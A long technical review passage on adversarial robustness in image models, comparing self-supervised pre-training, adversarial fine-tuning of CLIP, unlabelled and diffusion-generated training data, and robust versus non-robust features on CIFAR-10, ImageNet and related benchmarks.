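Encoders pre-trained without adversarial examples have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, so methods that reach 45% or 50% must get most of it from adversarial examples at some stage of training. A sceptic about pre-training could further argue that nearly all the robustness comes from adversarial examples in the last stage, and that pre-training only provides good starting weights. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that varied the two stages separately.

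### Three pretext tasks on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness*, Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2020) pre-trained encoders on rotation prediction, jigsaw puzzles and Selfie, in which the network chooses from several patches to fill each gap in an image. All three are classification tasks, so PGD can attack the network in the same way as an image classifier.

"Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning" compares models pre-trained on clean images, on attacked images, or not at all. The models were then fine-tuned on clean or attacked images, either by training all the weights or by freezing the pre-trained ones. Both stages used the CIFAR-10 training set, so pre-training added no new images. The table gives results with rotation prediction as the pre-training task, tested under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

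| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All weights, attacked images | 84.72% | 47.22% | 99 |
| Standard | All weights, attacked images | 86.66% | 50.95% | 45 |
| Adversarial | All weights, attacked images | 85.66% | 50.40% | 46 |
| Adversarial | Encoder frozen, attacked images | 82.32% | 45.10% | 47 |
| Adversarial | Encoder frozen, clean images | 86.83% | 18.22% | 99 |
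| Adversarial | All weights, clean images | 94.79% | 0.00% | 92 |

These results support the view that the robustness comes mainly from adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning from random weights gave 47.22% robust accuracy, and rotation pre-training added less than four percentage points. Fine-tuning all the weights on clean images gave 0.00% robust accuracy for every task and every kind of pre-training.

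Pre-training had a larger effect on speed. The last column shows how many of the 100 scheduled epochs of fine-tuning the reported network needed, and pre-training cut this number by about half. This count excludes pre-training itself, so the saving applies only to someone who can reuse an existing encoder.

The way Chen and colleagues chose their networks may also favour pre-training. From each run, they kept the network with the best clean accuracy on held-out images. That criterion can miss the overfitting common late in adversarial training. The network without pre-training came from epoch 99 and the pre-trained ones from epochs 45 to 60, so part of the difference could come from stopping earlier.

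### Does pre-training need attacks?

Chen and colleagues present adversarial pre-training as their main contribution. Adversarial pre-training on Selfie gave their largest gain from a single task, 3.83 points, but standard pre-training on Selfie already gave 3.20. For the other two tasks, adversarial pre-training did slightly worse than standard pre-training. They also tried adding random noise to the pre-training images instead of attacking them. The table gives robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning.

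| Task | Standard pre-training | Pre-training with noise | Adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 50.42% | 50.23% | 51.05% |
| Rotation | 50.95% | 51.25% | 50.40% |
| Jigsaw | 50.94% | 50.94% | 49.61% |

(The two 50.94% results for jigsaw also have the same clean accuracy and number of epochs, so one of them may be a copying error.)

The differences within each row are too small to mean much. In another comparison, the paper reports 48.83% for adversarial pre-training on jigsaw, and that 0.78-point discrepancy is larger than Selfie's 0.63-point advantage. These results therefore provide no good evidence that making pre-training adversarial improves the result when fine-tuning is adversarial and updates all the weights.

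Attacks during pre-training matter more if the encoder stays frozen. When the remaining layers were adversarially trained, an encoder pre-trained on attacked rotations reached 45.10%, compared with 34.23% for one pre-trained on noisy rotations. For Selfie, the figures were 37.65% and 30.57%. Jigsaw is again the exception, with 32.59% for attacks and 33.84% for noise. The experiment doesn't include the natural baseline, a frozen encoder with standard pre-training.

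In addition, only the first three blocks of the network were frozen. The later layers started from random weights and were trained on attacked images, so some of the robustness could have come from them. This probably explains why networks with encoders pre-trained only on noise still reached more than 30% robust accuracy.

### Combining the three tasks

Networks pre-trained on different tasks were vulnerable to somewhat different attacks. Attacks computed against the Selfie network fooled it on 48.95% of test images, but fooled each of the other two on only about 39%. Chen and colleagues tried to use this difference in two ways.

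One was to pre-train a single encoder on all three tasks while encouraging the tasks to be vulnerable in different directions. For each task, they computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels and scaled it to length 1. With these gradients as the columns of a matrix G, diversity is

$$g = \log \det(G^\top G)$$

For two tasks whose gradients have cosine similarity c, this term equals log(1 − c²). It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and −1.66 when c is 0.9. After adversarial fine-tuning, the encoder trained with the term had 52.22% robust accuracy and 83.00% clean accuracy. Without it, robust accuracy was 49.53%, below that of Selfie alone.

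The other way was to fine-tune three networks separately and average their predictions. This gave the paper's best result, 54.64% robust accuracy with 86.04% clean accuracy. This result is weak evidence for pre-training, though, because averaging three adversarially trained networks may help however they were initialised. The main results don't include the obvious control, an average of three networks trained from different random weights.

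### Pre-training or an extra loss?

A pretext task can also run alongside adversarial training, as in the 2019 work on rotation prediction. Chen and colleagues compared that arrangement with their own. Pre-training on rotations gave 1.97 points higher clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy under PGD was only 0.74 points lower. It also did better, by 1.03 to 6.53 points, against all 12 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on.

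Kucer and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the extra loss. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and tested two kinds of adversarial pre-training. One limited the total change to an image, and the other limited the change to each pixel, as the attacks in fine-tuning and testing did.

| Adversarial pre-training | Extra pretext loss in the last stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
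| None | No | 85.29% | 44.01% |
| Total change limited | No | 84.67% | 45.91% |
| Change per pixel limited | No | 85.37% | 43.70% |
| None | Yes | 84.61% | 48.11% |
| Total change limited | Yes | 83.78% | 47.37% |
| Change per pixel limited | Yes | 84.08% | 47.16% |

Pre-training against the same kind of attack as in the test did not help. The extra loss added about four points, and combining it with pre-training added nothing further. Another table in the paper gives 44.69% for the method in the first row, so differences of around 0.7 points may be due to chance. The gain from the extra loss is much larger than that, but the 1.9-point gain in the second row is less certain.

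This may be because an extra loss constrains the weights until training ends, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite what the network learned in pre-training. But that can't be the full explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that the two arrangements worked about equally well with a larger network.

### What adversarial training does to the features

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, looked inside the networks. They trained ResNet-50s with SimCLR, with supervised contrastive learning and with ordinary supervised learning, with and without attacks. They then compared the features of clean and attacked images at each layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

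$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X, X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Y)}}$$

X and Y are two sets of features for the same images, and HSIC is the measure MIMIR uses for its information penalty. CKA is 1 if both sets arrange the images in the same way, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

After standard training, the features of clean and attacked images differed greatly, especially in the last layers. Adversarial training made them similar under all three schemes. It also made the networks more similar to one another, which suggests that the choice of pre-training task matters less once training includes attacks.

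The contrastive network was a partial exception. After adversarial pre-training alone, the similarity between its clean and attacked features dipped in the middle layers, and it was less robust than the other two networks. Full adversarial fine-tuning reduced the dip and made it the most robust of the three, but barely changed the two that had used labels in pre-training. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that greater similarity between clean and attacked features improves robustness. The correlation is not very surprising, because an attack that hardly changes the final features will seldom change the predicted class.

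In a more telling experiment in their appendix, they adversarially pre-trained the contrastive encoder on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on clean images. A PGD attack on the contrastive loss at 8/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 70.13% to 65.88%, but a PGD attack on the classification loss reduced it to 11.91%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 42.44% under the first attack and 7.83% under the second.

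So an encoder can resist attacks on its pretext task and still be easy to fool in classification. The 11.91% is unusually low. ACL and DynACL reached about 38% and 45% with a similar classifier under the stronger AutoAttack, so better pre-training narrows the gap. But the low figure helps explain why adversarial fine-tuning is so useful after contrastive pre-training, since it's the first stage in which the attacks target the classes.

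### Making CLIP robust after pre-training

If pre-training needs no attacks, people can make an existing encoder robust afterwards. Much of this work uses CLIP, which learned from more than 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Researchers want adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset to protect this ability on others.

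TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, fine-tunes the image encoder f on attacked ImageNet images and leaves the text encoder g frozen. For an attacked image x′ of class y, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x'),\, g(c_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x'),\, g(c_k))}}$$

where c_k is the phrase for class k. This is ordinary adversarial training with CLIP's text features as the classifier.

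FARE, from Christian Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, doesn't use labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, and trains the new encoder to solve

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|^2$$

The attack moves an image's features away from their original CLIP values, and training moves them back. DeACL does much the same with a SimCLR encoder as its teacher.

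*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) measured how TeCoA's and FARE's attacks differ. Clean ImageNet images had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 with the phrase for their class and 0.313 with a detailed caption. TeCoA's attack lowered these to 0.120 and 0.203, and FARE's to 0.170 and 0.157. TeCoA therefore trains mostly against attacks on the class name, while FARE trains against a more general disruption of the image's features.

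This affects what the encoder keeps. In the same study, TeCoA had 63.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet but averaged 43.3% on 16 other datasets, while FARE had 50.6% on ImageNet and averaged 50.3% on the others. Waseda and colleagues attribute TeCoA's lower accuracy on the other datasets to overfitting to the ImageNet classes. They also criticise FARE, because real attackers use class names and FARE's training gives no guidance about which changes in meaning matter. Their method combines FARE's objective with attacks on detailed captions, and averages 51.6% clean accuracy on the 16 datasets.

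#### Keeping CLIP's own objective

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's pre-training as closely as possible. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million images and captions from the web in place of ImageNet. For a batch of N pairs, it minimizes CLIP's contrastive loss on the attacked images:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

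Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between attacked image i and caption j. The first term matches each image to its caption and the second matches each caption to its image. PGD perturbs all the images in the batch together, because each image's loss depends on the others.

The full version adds two penalties. One limits how far the features of an attacked image move from those of the clean image, and from those that the original CLIP gives the attacked image. The other limits the same two differences in the probabilities that the image matches each caption. The table gives averages over 14 datasets from tests by Xing and colleagues, who trained all the methods with a budget of 1/255.

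| Encoder | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

CLIP's pre-training alone gave practically no robustness, even at this very small budget. All three methods added some at the cost of clean accuracy, with FARE losing the least and gaining the least. None of them copes well with larger perturbations. At 4/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.49% for TeCoA and 4.15% for basic AdvFLYP. (Waseda and colleagues report 21.8% for TeCoA at 4/255, presumably because they trained it against stronger attacks.)

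TGA-ZSR, a fourth method in the same tests, trains CLIP to attend to the right parts of an attacked image. It had 37.93% robust accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, so PGD results alone are not reliable evidence of robustness.

The results for AdvFLYP support its choice of data more than its choice of loss. When Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with class names as captions, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.23%, slightly below TeCoA's. Replacing the class names with captions generated by another model improved on earlier methods, but by less than web data did. So varied text seems to help, and varied images probably do too.

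The fine-tuning data also determine where the encoder is robust. PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA with a penalty for departing from the original CLIP, had 39.42% robust accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, compared with 31.15% for the full AdvFLYP. On four variants of ImageNet, which include drawings and unusual photographs, AdvFLYP was ahead by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

### ZePAD

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, published at ICLR 2026, considers a weaker attacker, who designs perturbations on a public encoder without knowing the victim's task. The defence, ZePAD, is meant to stop such attacks across many tasks after a single round of adversarial tuning, without losing clean accuracy.

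ZePAD combines three encoders. Two are public encoders with different kinds of self-supervised pre-training, which the defender then tunes on attacked images. The defender trains the third on clean local data. The loss for the two public encoders is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\left[D^b_{ij}\log\frac{D^b_{ij}}{D^a_{ij}} + (1-D^b_{ij})\log\frac{1-D^b_{ij}}{1-D^a_{ij}}\right]$$

L_class is the classification loss on attacked images, and λ is 20. D_ij is a normalised distance between the features of images i and j, where b marks clean (benign) images and a marks attacked ones. The second term therefore keeps the relative distances between images the same under attack, instead of fixing each image's features separately.

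At test time, each encoder has its own classifier. If m is the highest class probability from a classifier, its vote has a weight proportional to

$$c = m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

Suppose one classifier's highest probability, m, is 0.95 and the other two have 0.60. The values of c are about 3.66, 0.81 and 0.81, so the confident classifier gets 69% of the weight, compared with 44% if the weights were proportional to m. The idea is that the encoder trained on clean images will be more confident on clean images, and the other two will be more confident on attacked ones.

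The table below shows results against the AdvEncoder attack at 10/255, averaged over 11 kinds of self-supervised encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the results for one round of tuning on a different task.

| Adversarial tuning data | Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
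| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 82.63% | 84.86% | 52.03% | 73.19% |

These accuracies aren't directly comparable to the PGD and AutoAttack figures above. ZePAD's 78.27% at 10/255 with three ResNet-18s mostly reflects an easier test, in which the attacker designs the perturbation on the public encoder and not on the finished system. Even in the paper's "white-box" test, where the attacker has both public encoders, PGD doesn't attack the three tuned encoders and their classifiers together.

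In an ablation of ZePAD for one encoder and dataset, accuracy under attack was 35.46% without a defence and 74.71% with the full method. Using three encoders with no adversarial tuning raised it to 59.40%, more than half of the improvement. Each of these encoders is presumably fragile by itself, so the gain comes from using encoders that are not all fooled by the same perturbations. An attacker who could target all three at once would probably remove much of this gain.

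ZePAD can also lower accuracy on clean images. In the white-box test on CIFAR-10, it averaged 92.87%, compared with 94.81% for the undefended encoders.

### When adversarial examples have to enter training

Robustness seems to depend on whether the last training stage that changes the encoder includes adversarial examples. That stage can come after pre-training, as TeCoA and FARE show, and it doesn't require labels. It can also be pre-training itself. DeACL and DynACL stay robust with a linear classifier trained only on clean images, because training the classifier doesn't change the encoder's weights. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore seems necessary when the whole network is fine-tuned, but not when the encoder is frozen.

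Fine-tuning on clean images can remove robustness completely because nothing in the ordinary loss preserves it. Chen and colleagues started fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1 and continued for around 90 epochs, which is close to retraining the network, so robustness had little chance of surviving. We can't infer from their 0.00% how much would survive a few epochs at a much lower rate.

Pre-training can also add far more than the three or four points seen in these CIFAR-10 experiments. In the MIMIR experiments, ordinary masked pre-training before adversarial fine-tuning raised a small vision transformer's robust accuracy from 26% to 50%. TeCoA and FARE fine-tune CLIP only on ImageNet, so its ability to recognise the contents of 14 other datasets must come from pre-training. In these cases, adversarial fine-tuning supplies the resistance to attack, but the pre-trained features determine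 how much accuracy there is to protect.

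## Would more training images do the same?

Self-supervised pre-training can use unlabelled images, so its gains might come from training on more images, with the choice of pretext task mattering little. With frozen encoders, contrastive pre-training beat supervised adversarial training by 18 points on STL-10, which has many more unlabelled images than labelled ones. It only matched supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where both methods used the same 50,000 images. The extra images in STL-10 would explain this difference.

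### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a simple problem in which one example is enough for high clean accuracy but not for high robust accuracy. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example x has d values, drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ for one class and on −θ for the other:

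$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\| = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$$

Here c is a small constant. Each value contains a signal of about 1, which is much smaller than the noise when d is large. A linear classifier can learn from one example by using that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. The weights are noisy too, but the classifier adds up d values for each new example, so the signal accumulates while the noise mostly cancels. This makes the classifier at least 99% accurate.

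An attacker can exploit the noise in the weights. Changing every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the class score by ε times the total size of the weights, or roughly εσd. The signal in the score is about d, so the attack succeeds once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. To keep the attack's effect below d, the classifier needs

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

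Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, up to a constant, and that no learning algorithm needs far fewer. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, average robust accuracy is at most about 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so in this model robust learning at the same ε would need seven times as many examples, while ordinary learning would still need only one.

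The extra data isn't necessary for every kind of image. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1. Rounding to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. MNIST's digits are almost purely black and white. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed there but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Unlabelled images with guessed labels

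A robust classifier has to give the same answer for an image and its close neighbours, which can be checked without knowing the right answer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use this idea in a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess a label, called a pseudo-label, for each unlabelled image.
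3. Adversarially train a new classifier on both sets of images.

The first classifier doesn't need to be robust, because it only labels clean images. In the Gaussian problem, Carmon and colleagues prove that robust learning needs no more labels than ordinary learning, as long as there are enough unlabelled examples. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many examples as the one for fully labelled data, but this factor doesn't grow with d.

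The 500,000 extra pictures for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that also supplied CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. These tests predate AutoAttack. Self-training without attacks during training left robust accuracy at 0%, so unlabelled images, like pretext tasks, cannot replace adversarial examples.

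Their experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, isolates the value of the labels because the extra images have true labels. Robust accuracy is measured against perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

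Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, developed a similar method at the same time and tested it with fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best supervised method had 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and giving those images their true labels raised it only slightly further, to 55.5%.

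### How good do the guesses and the images have to be?

Wrong pseudo-labels do surprisingly little harm. When Uesato and colleagues gave about half of the images wrong labels at random, robust accuracy was still 8 points higher than without unlabelled images. They explain this by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + P(\text{an attack changes the prediction})$$

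Only the clean error depends on the labels. The other part is usually the larger of the two on test images, and training can reduce it even on an image with the wrong label.

*Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) found that more accurate pseudo-labels improve robust accuracy when the amount of unlabelled data is fixed. This is compatible with the results of Uesato and colleagues, who saw little change while 7% to 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong but a clear decline at higher error rates. Self-supervision may therefore help indirectly, by making pseudo-labels more accurate. ACL's strong result with 1% of the labels, for example, depended on a contrastive encoder that guessed most of the other labels correctly.

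The images also have to be relevant. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 web images to the full CIFAR-10 training set and measured 53.35% robust accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 52.58% for TRADES. With 500,000 images, robust accuracy fell to 48.99%, which they attribute to more pictures from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues benefited from 500,000 images, perhaps because they had trained a classifier specifically to reject such pictures.

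### Images generated by a diffusion model

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated up to 50 million images with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. They kept each epoch at 50,000 images, so training the classifier took no longer than before. An epoch might contain, for instance, 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for the same network after 400 epochs, and at the epoch that did best on held-out images.

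| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network overfits and loses nine points by the end of training. Adding 500,000 generated images prevents this, and further images help little for a network of this size. A larger network trained for longer on 50 million images reached 70.69%.

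Self-supervision also helps when pre-training adds no images. Rotation prediction added 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, and ACL pre-training added about 3.5. This is the most obvious defense of self-supervision, but it is weaker because Wang and colleagues gained ten points without any new photographs. Both approaches seem to get more out of the same photographs, and reduced overfitting could explain much of the benefit in each case.

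The generator also makes the two explanations harder to separate, because a diffusion model learns by removing noise, which is a pretext task. The version in the table was trained with the class of each image. A version trained without classes, whose generated images were labelled by a classifier, gave 62.45% with 1 million images, compared with 63.35% for the version in the table. Nearly all the benefit therefore remains when the generator learns from the images alone. Self-supervision may have improved robustness more by producing training images than by producing features.

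New photographs can still raise robust accuracy a lot. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet itself, and 31.30% with images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) trained classifiers to align their features with those of a diffusion model, and found that this consistently improved adversarial training beyond what generated images alone achieve. This result is harder to explain by the number of images, so a denoising network's features seem to be useful apart from the images it generates.

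### How far more images can go

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One of them predicts the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

A, α and β are fitted constants. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Less realistic images raise E, so adding more of them can't fully make up for their poor quality.

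With good images, the best use of extra computation is to increase the network's size (N) and the number of training images (D) at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computation, each should be about ten times as large. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its training set. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% using less than a third as many weights.

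They estimate that raising their best network's 73.71% to the human level would require roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 high-end graphics cards about 3,000 years. Some other improvement is needed, but the scaling laws give no reason to think it has to be a pretext task.

The two classifiers that set records on CIFAR-10 in 2023 and 2024 were trained on generated images and had no self-supervised pre-training. Self-supervised pre-training is more competitive on ImageNet, as MIMIR's result with a ViT-B showed.

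### Few labels and many images

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared a pretext task directly with pseudo-labelling. Their method, BYORL, is an adversarial version of BYOL. It attacks one view of an image to make the encoder predict the other view's features as badly as possible, then trains the encoder to predict them correctly from the attacked view. They then froze the encoder and adversarially trained a linear classifier on the labelled images.

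Gowal and colleagues compared their method with Uesato and colleagues' pseudo-labelling, using the same architectures and images for both. They varied the share of CIFAR-10 labels from 1% (500 images) to 100%, with and without Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 extra images. They tested both methods against a strong combination of attacks that included parts of AutoAttack.

At 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate under attack as pseudo-labelling when labels were scarce, but a few points worse when they were plentiful. Across the experiments, BYORL with 1% of the labels matched or beat pseudo-labelling with 10% to 20%. BYORL's features also worked better for the other classes in CIFAR-100, where a linear classifier had 14.82% robust accuracy with them and 7.21% with those from pseudo-labelling. On STL-10, the two were about equal.

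BYORL also benefited from more images. Against attacks that limit the total change to an image, its robust accuracy with 500 labels was 65.43%, and 75.50% when pre-training included the extra images. The network pre-trained on the extra images was also wider, but at 8/255 the same widening made no difference without them. Using all the labels raised the figure only to 77.61%. So extra images can add about ten points even with the same pretext task, though changing the task can also make a large difference without adding images.

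This is good evidence that pre-training is useful when labels are scarce, but weaker evidence that it produces more robust features. The pseudo-labels must have contained many mistakes, because they came from an ordinary classifier trained on as few as 500 images. Pseudo-labels from a self-supervised encoder would probably have been more accurate, and adversarial training on them might have closed much of the gap.

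Gowal and colleagues also didn't match the computation used for BYORL and pseudo-labelling. BYORL pre-training ran for 1,000 epochs with 40 attack steps by default, and took 19 hours on 32 specialised processors for the smaller network and three days for the larger one. They don't report these figures for pseudo-labelling. Using fewer attack steps would have made BYORL less robust, since robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 43.41% with 40 PGD steps to 37.88% with ten and 1.05% with five.

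### A comparison at equal data and computation

To separate the two explanations, researchers could adversarially train the same network twice on one pool of labelled and unlabelled images, once from random weights and once from weights pre-trained on that pool with self-supervision. Both runs should use the same pseudo-labels, generated by a self-supervised encoder, so that neither benefits from better labels. They should also use the same total computation, including pre-training and attacks, so the network with random weights would train adversarially for longer.

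Equal robustness in the two networks would mean that the pretext task is useful only for guessing labels. If the pre-trained network were more robust even with every true label available, the number of images could not explain the difference. Repeating the test with larger pools of images, including generated ones, would show whether the advantage of pre-training shrinks as the number of images grows.

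Nobody appears to have run this full comparison. Gowal and colleagues come closest. They used the same images and architectures, but they used different pseudo-labels and didn't match the amount of computation. Wang and colleagues held the classifier's training time fixed while varying the number of images, but they didn't compare random weights with pre-trained ones.

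## Do self-supervised and supervised models share the same fragile features?

Comparing networks trained with the same data and computation could show whether a pretext task makes a network more robust, but not why. The explanations for a benefit all depend on what adversarial examples exploit. If they exploit faint patterns that help a network guess labels, a network that learns without labels is probably less dependent on those patterns. But leaving out the labels may change little if attacks exploit the way networks store information.

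### Useful patterns that an attack can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks change real patterns in images, which predict the label but which people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

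$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose the shape of an animal's ears has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and an attack can lower this by 0.2. Ear shape is robustly useful because a correlation of 0.4 remains. A faint fur texture might have a correlation of 0.9, but an attack might lower it by 1.5, to −0.6. The texture predicts the label better than ear shape does on clean images, but it points to the wrong class under attack. Ordinary training uses both features because its loss depends only on clean images.

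Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building new training sets. For the robust version of CIFAR-10, they took an adversarially trained network whose last layer of features is g. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels to minimise

$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The resulting image, x_r, keeps the label of x. The features that the robust network uses agree with this label. The other features come from the unrelated image, so they should not help predict it. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had good robust accuracy on the original test set. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary network as g produced a non-robust dataset, and a classifier trained on it had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

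"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether a network could learn from wrongly labelled images. Each image was perturbed until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, which became its label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. When the wrong label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled "cat", accuracy was still 43.7%, even though the visible content of the training images would have taught the network to classify dogs as cats. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the true classes of clean images.

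This would also explain why an attack designed on one network often fools another, since both learn the same fragile patterns. In line with this, the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were the easiest to fool with attacks designed on the original network. But Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that fragile features are the only cause of adversarial examples. In a response to their paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful about clean images.

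### What a model without labels should learn

A supervised loss rewards any pattern that predicts the label, however faint. A pretext task rewards patterns that help match two crops or fill in a hidden patch, so patterns that only predict labels do not directly lower the pretext loss. This gives some support to the idea that self-supervised networks rely on more robust cues such as shape.

These networks may still not be robust. A pretext task can have fragile features of its own, such as a faint pattern across a whole photograph that helps to match two crops of it. The encoder also needs a classifier on top, trained with labels, and that classifier will use any fragile features the encoder contains.

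The argument may also be wrong. If the fragile features are real properties of cats, such as fur texture, they should appear in both crops of a cat photograph and help with the pretext task too. Only experiments can show whether self-supervised models learn them.

### Do fragile features help other kinds of training?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a supervised network, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder and a diffusion model on robust and non-robust datasets of this type. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's features, using the same altered images, and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set.

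The four methods differ in accuracy even on ordinary images, so Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy after training on ordinary images. If SimCLR reached 80% after training on ordinary images and 40% after training on altered ones, its relative usefulness would be 0.5. Their overall measure is the lowest relative usefulness among the four methods.

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
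|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

With supervised learning alone, the original CIFAR-10 results of Ilyas and colleagues were nearly the same, at 0.854 and 0.823. Fragile features from a supervised network are evidently much less useful for the other kinds of training. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts for one kind of training, not real features of the objects.

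The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The non-robust images look like the unrelated photographs they started from, with a faint perturbation on top. A self-supervised encoder therefore trains on nearly ordinary photographs and probably learns features of the visible objects. The linear classifier then fails because it has to predict labels that don't match those objects. This shows that the encoder captures little of the faint patterns when clearer ones are available, but not that the patterns are unreal or that the encoder is poor. Training the linear classifier on ordinary labelled images would help to separate these possibilities.

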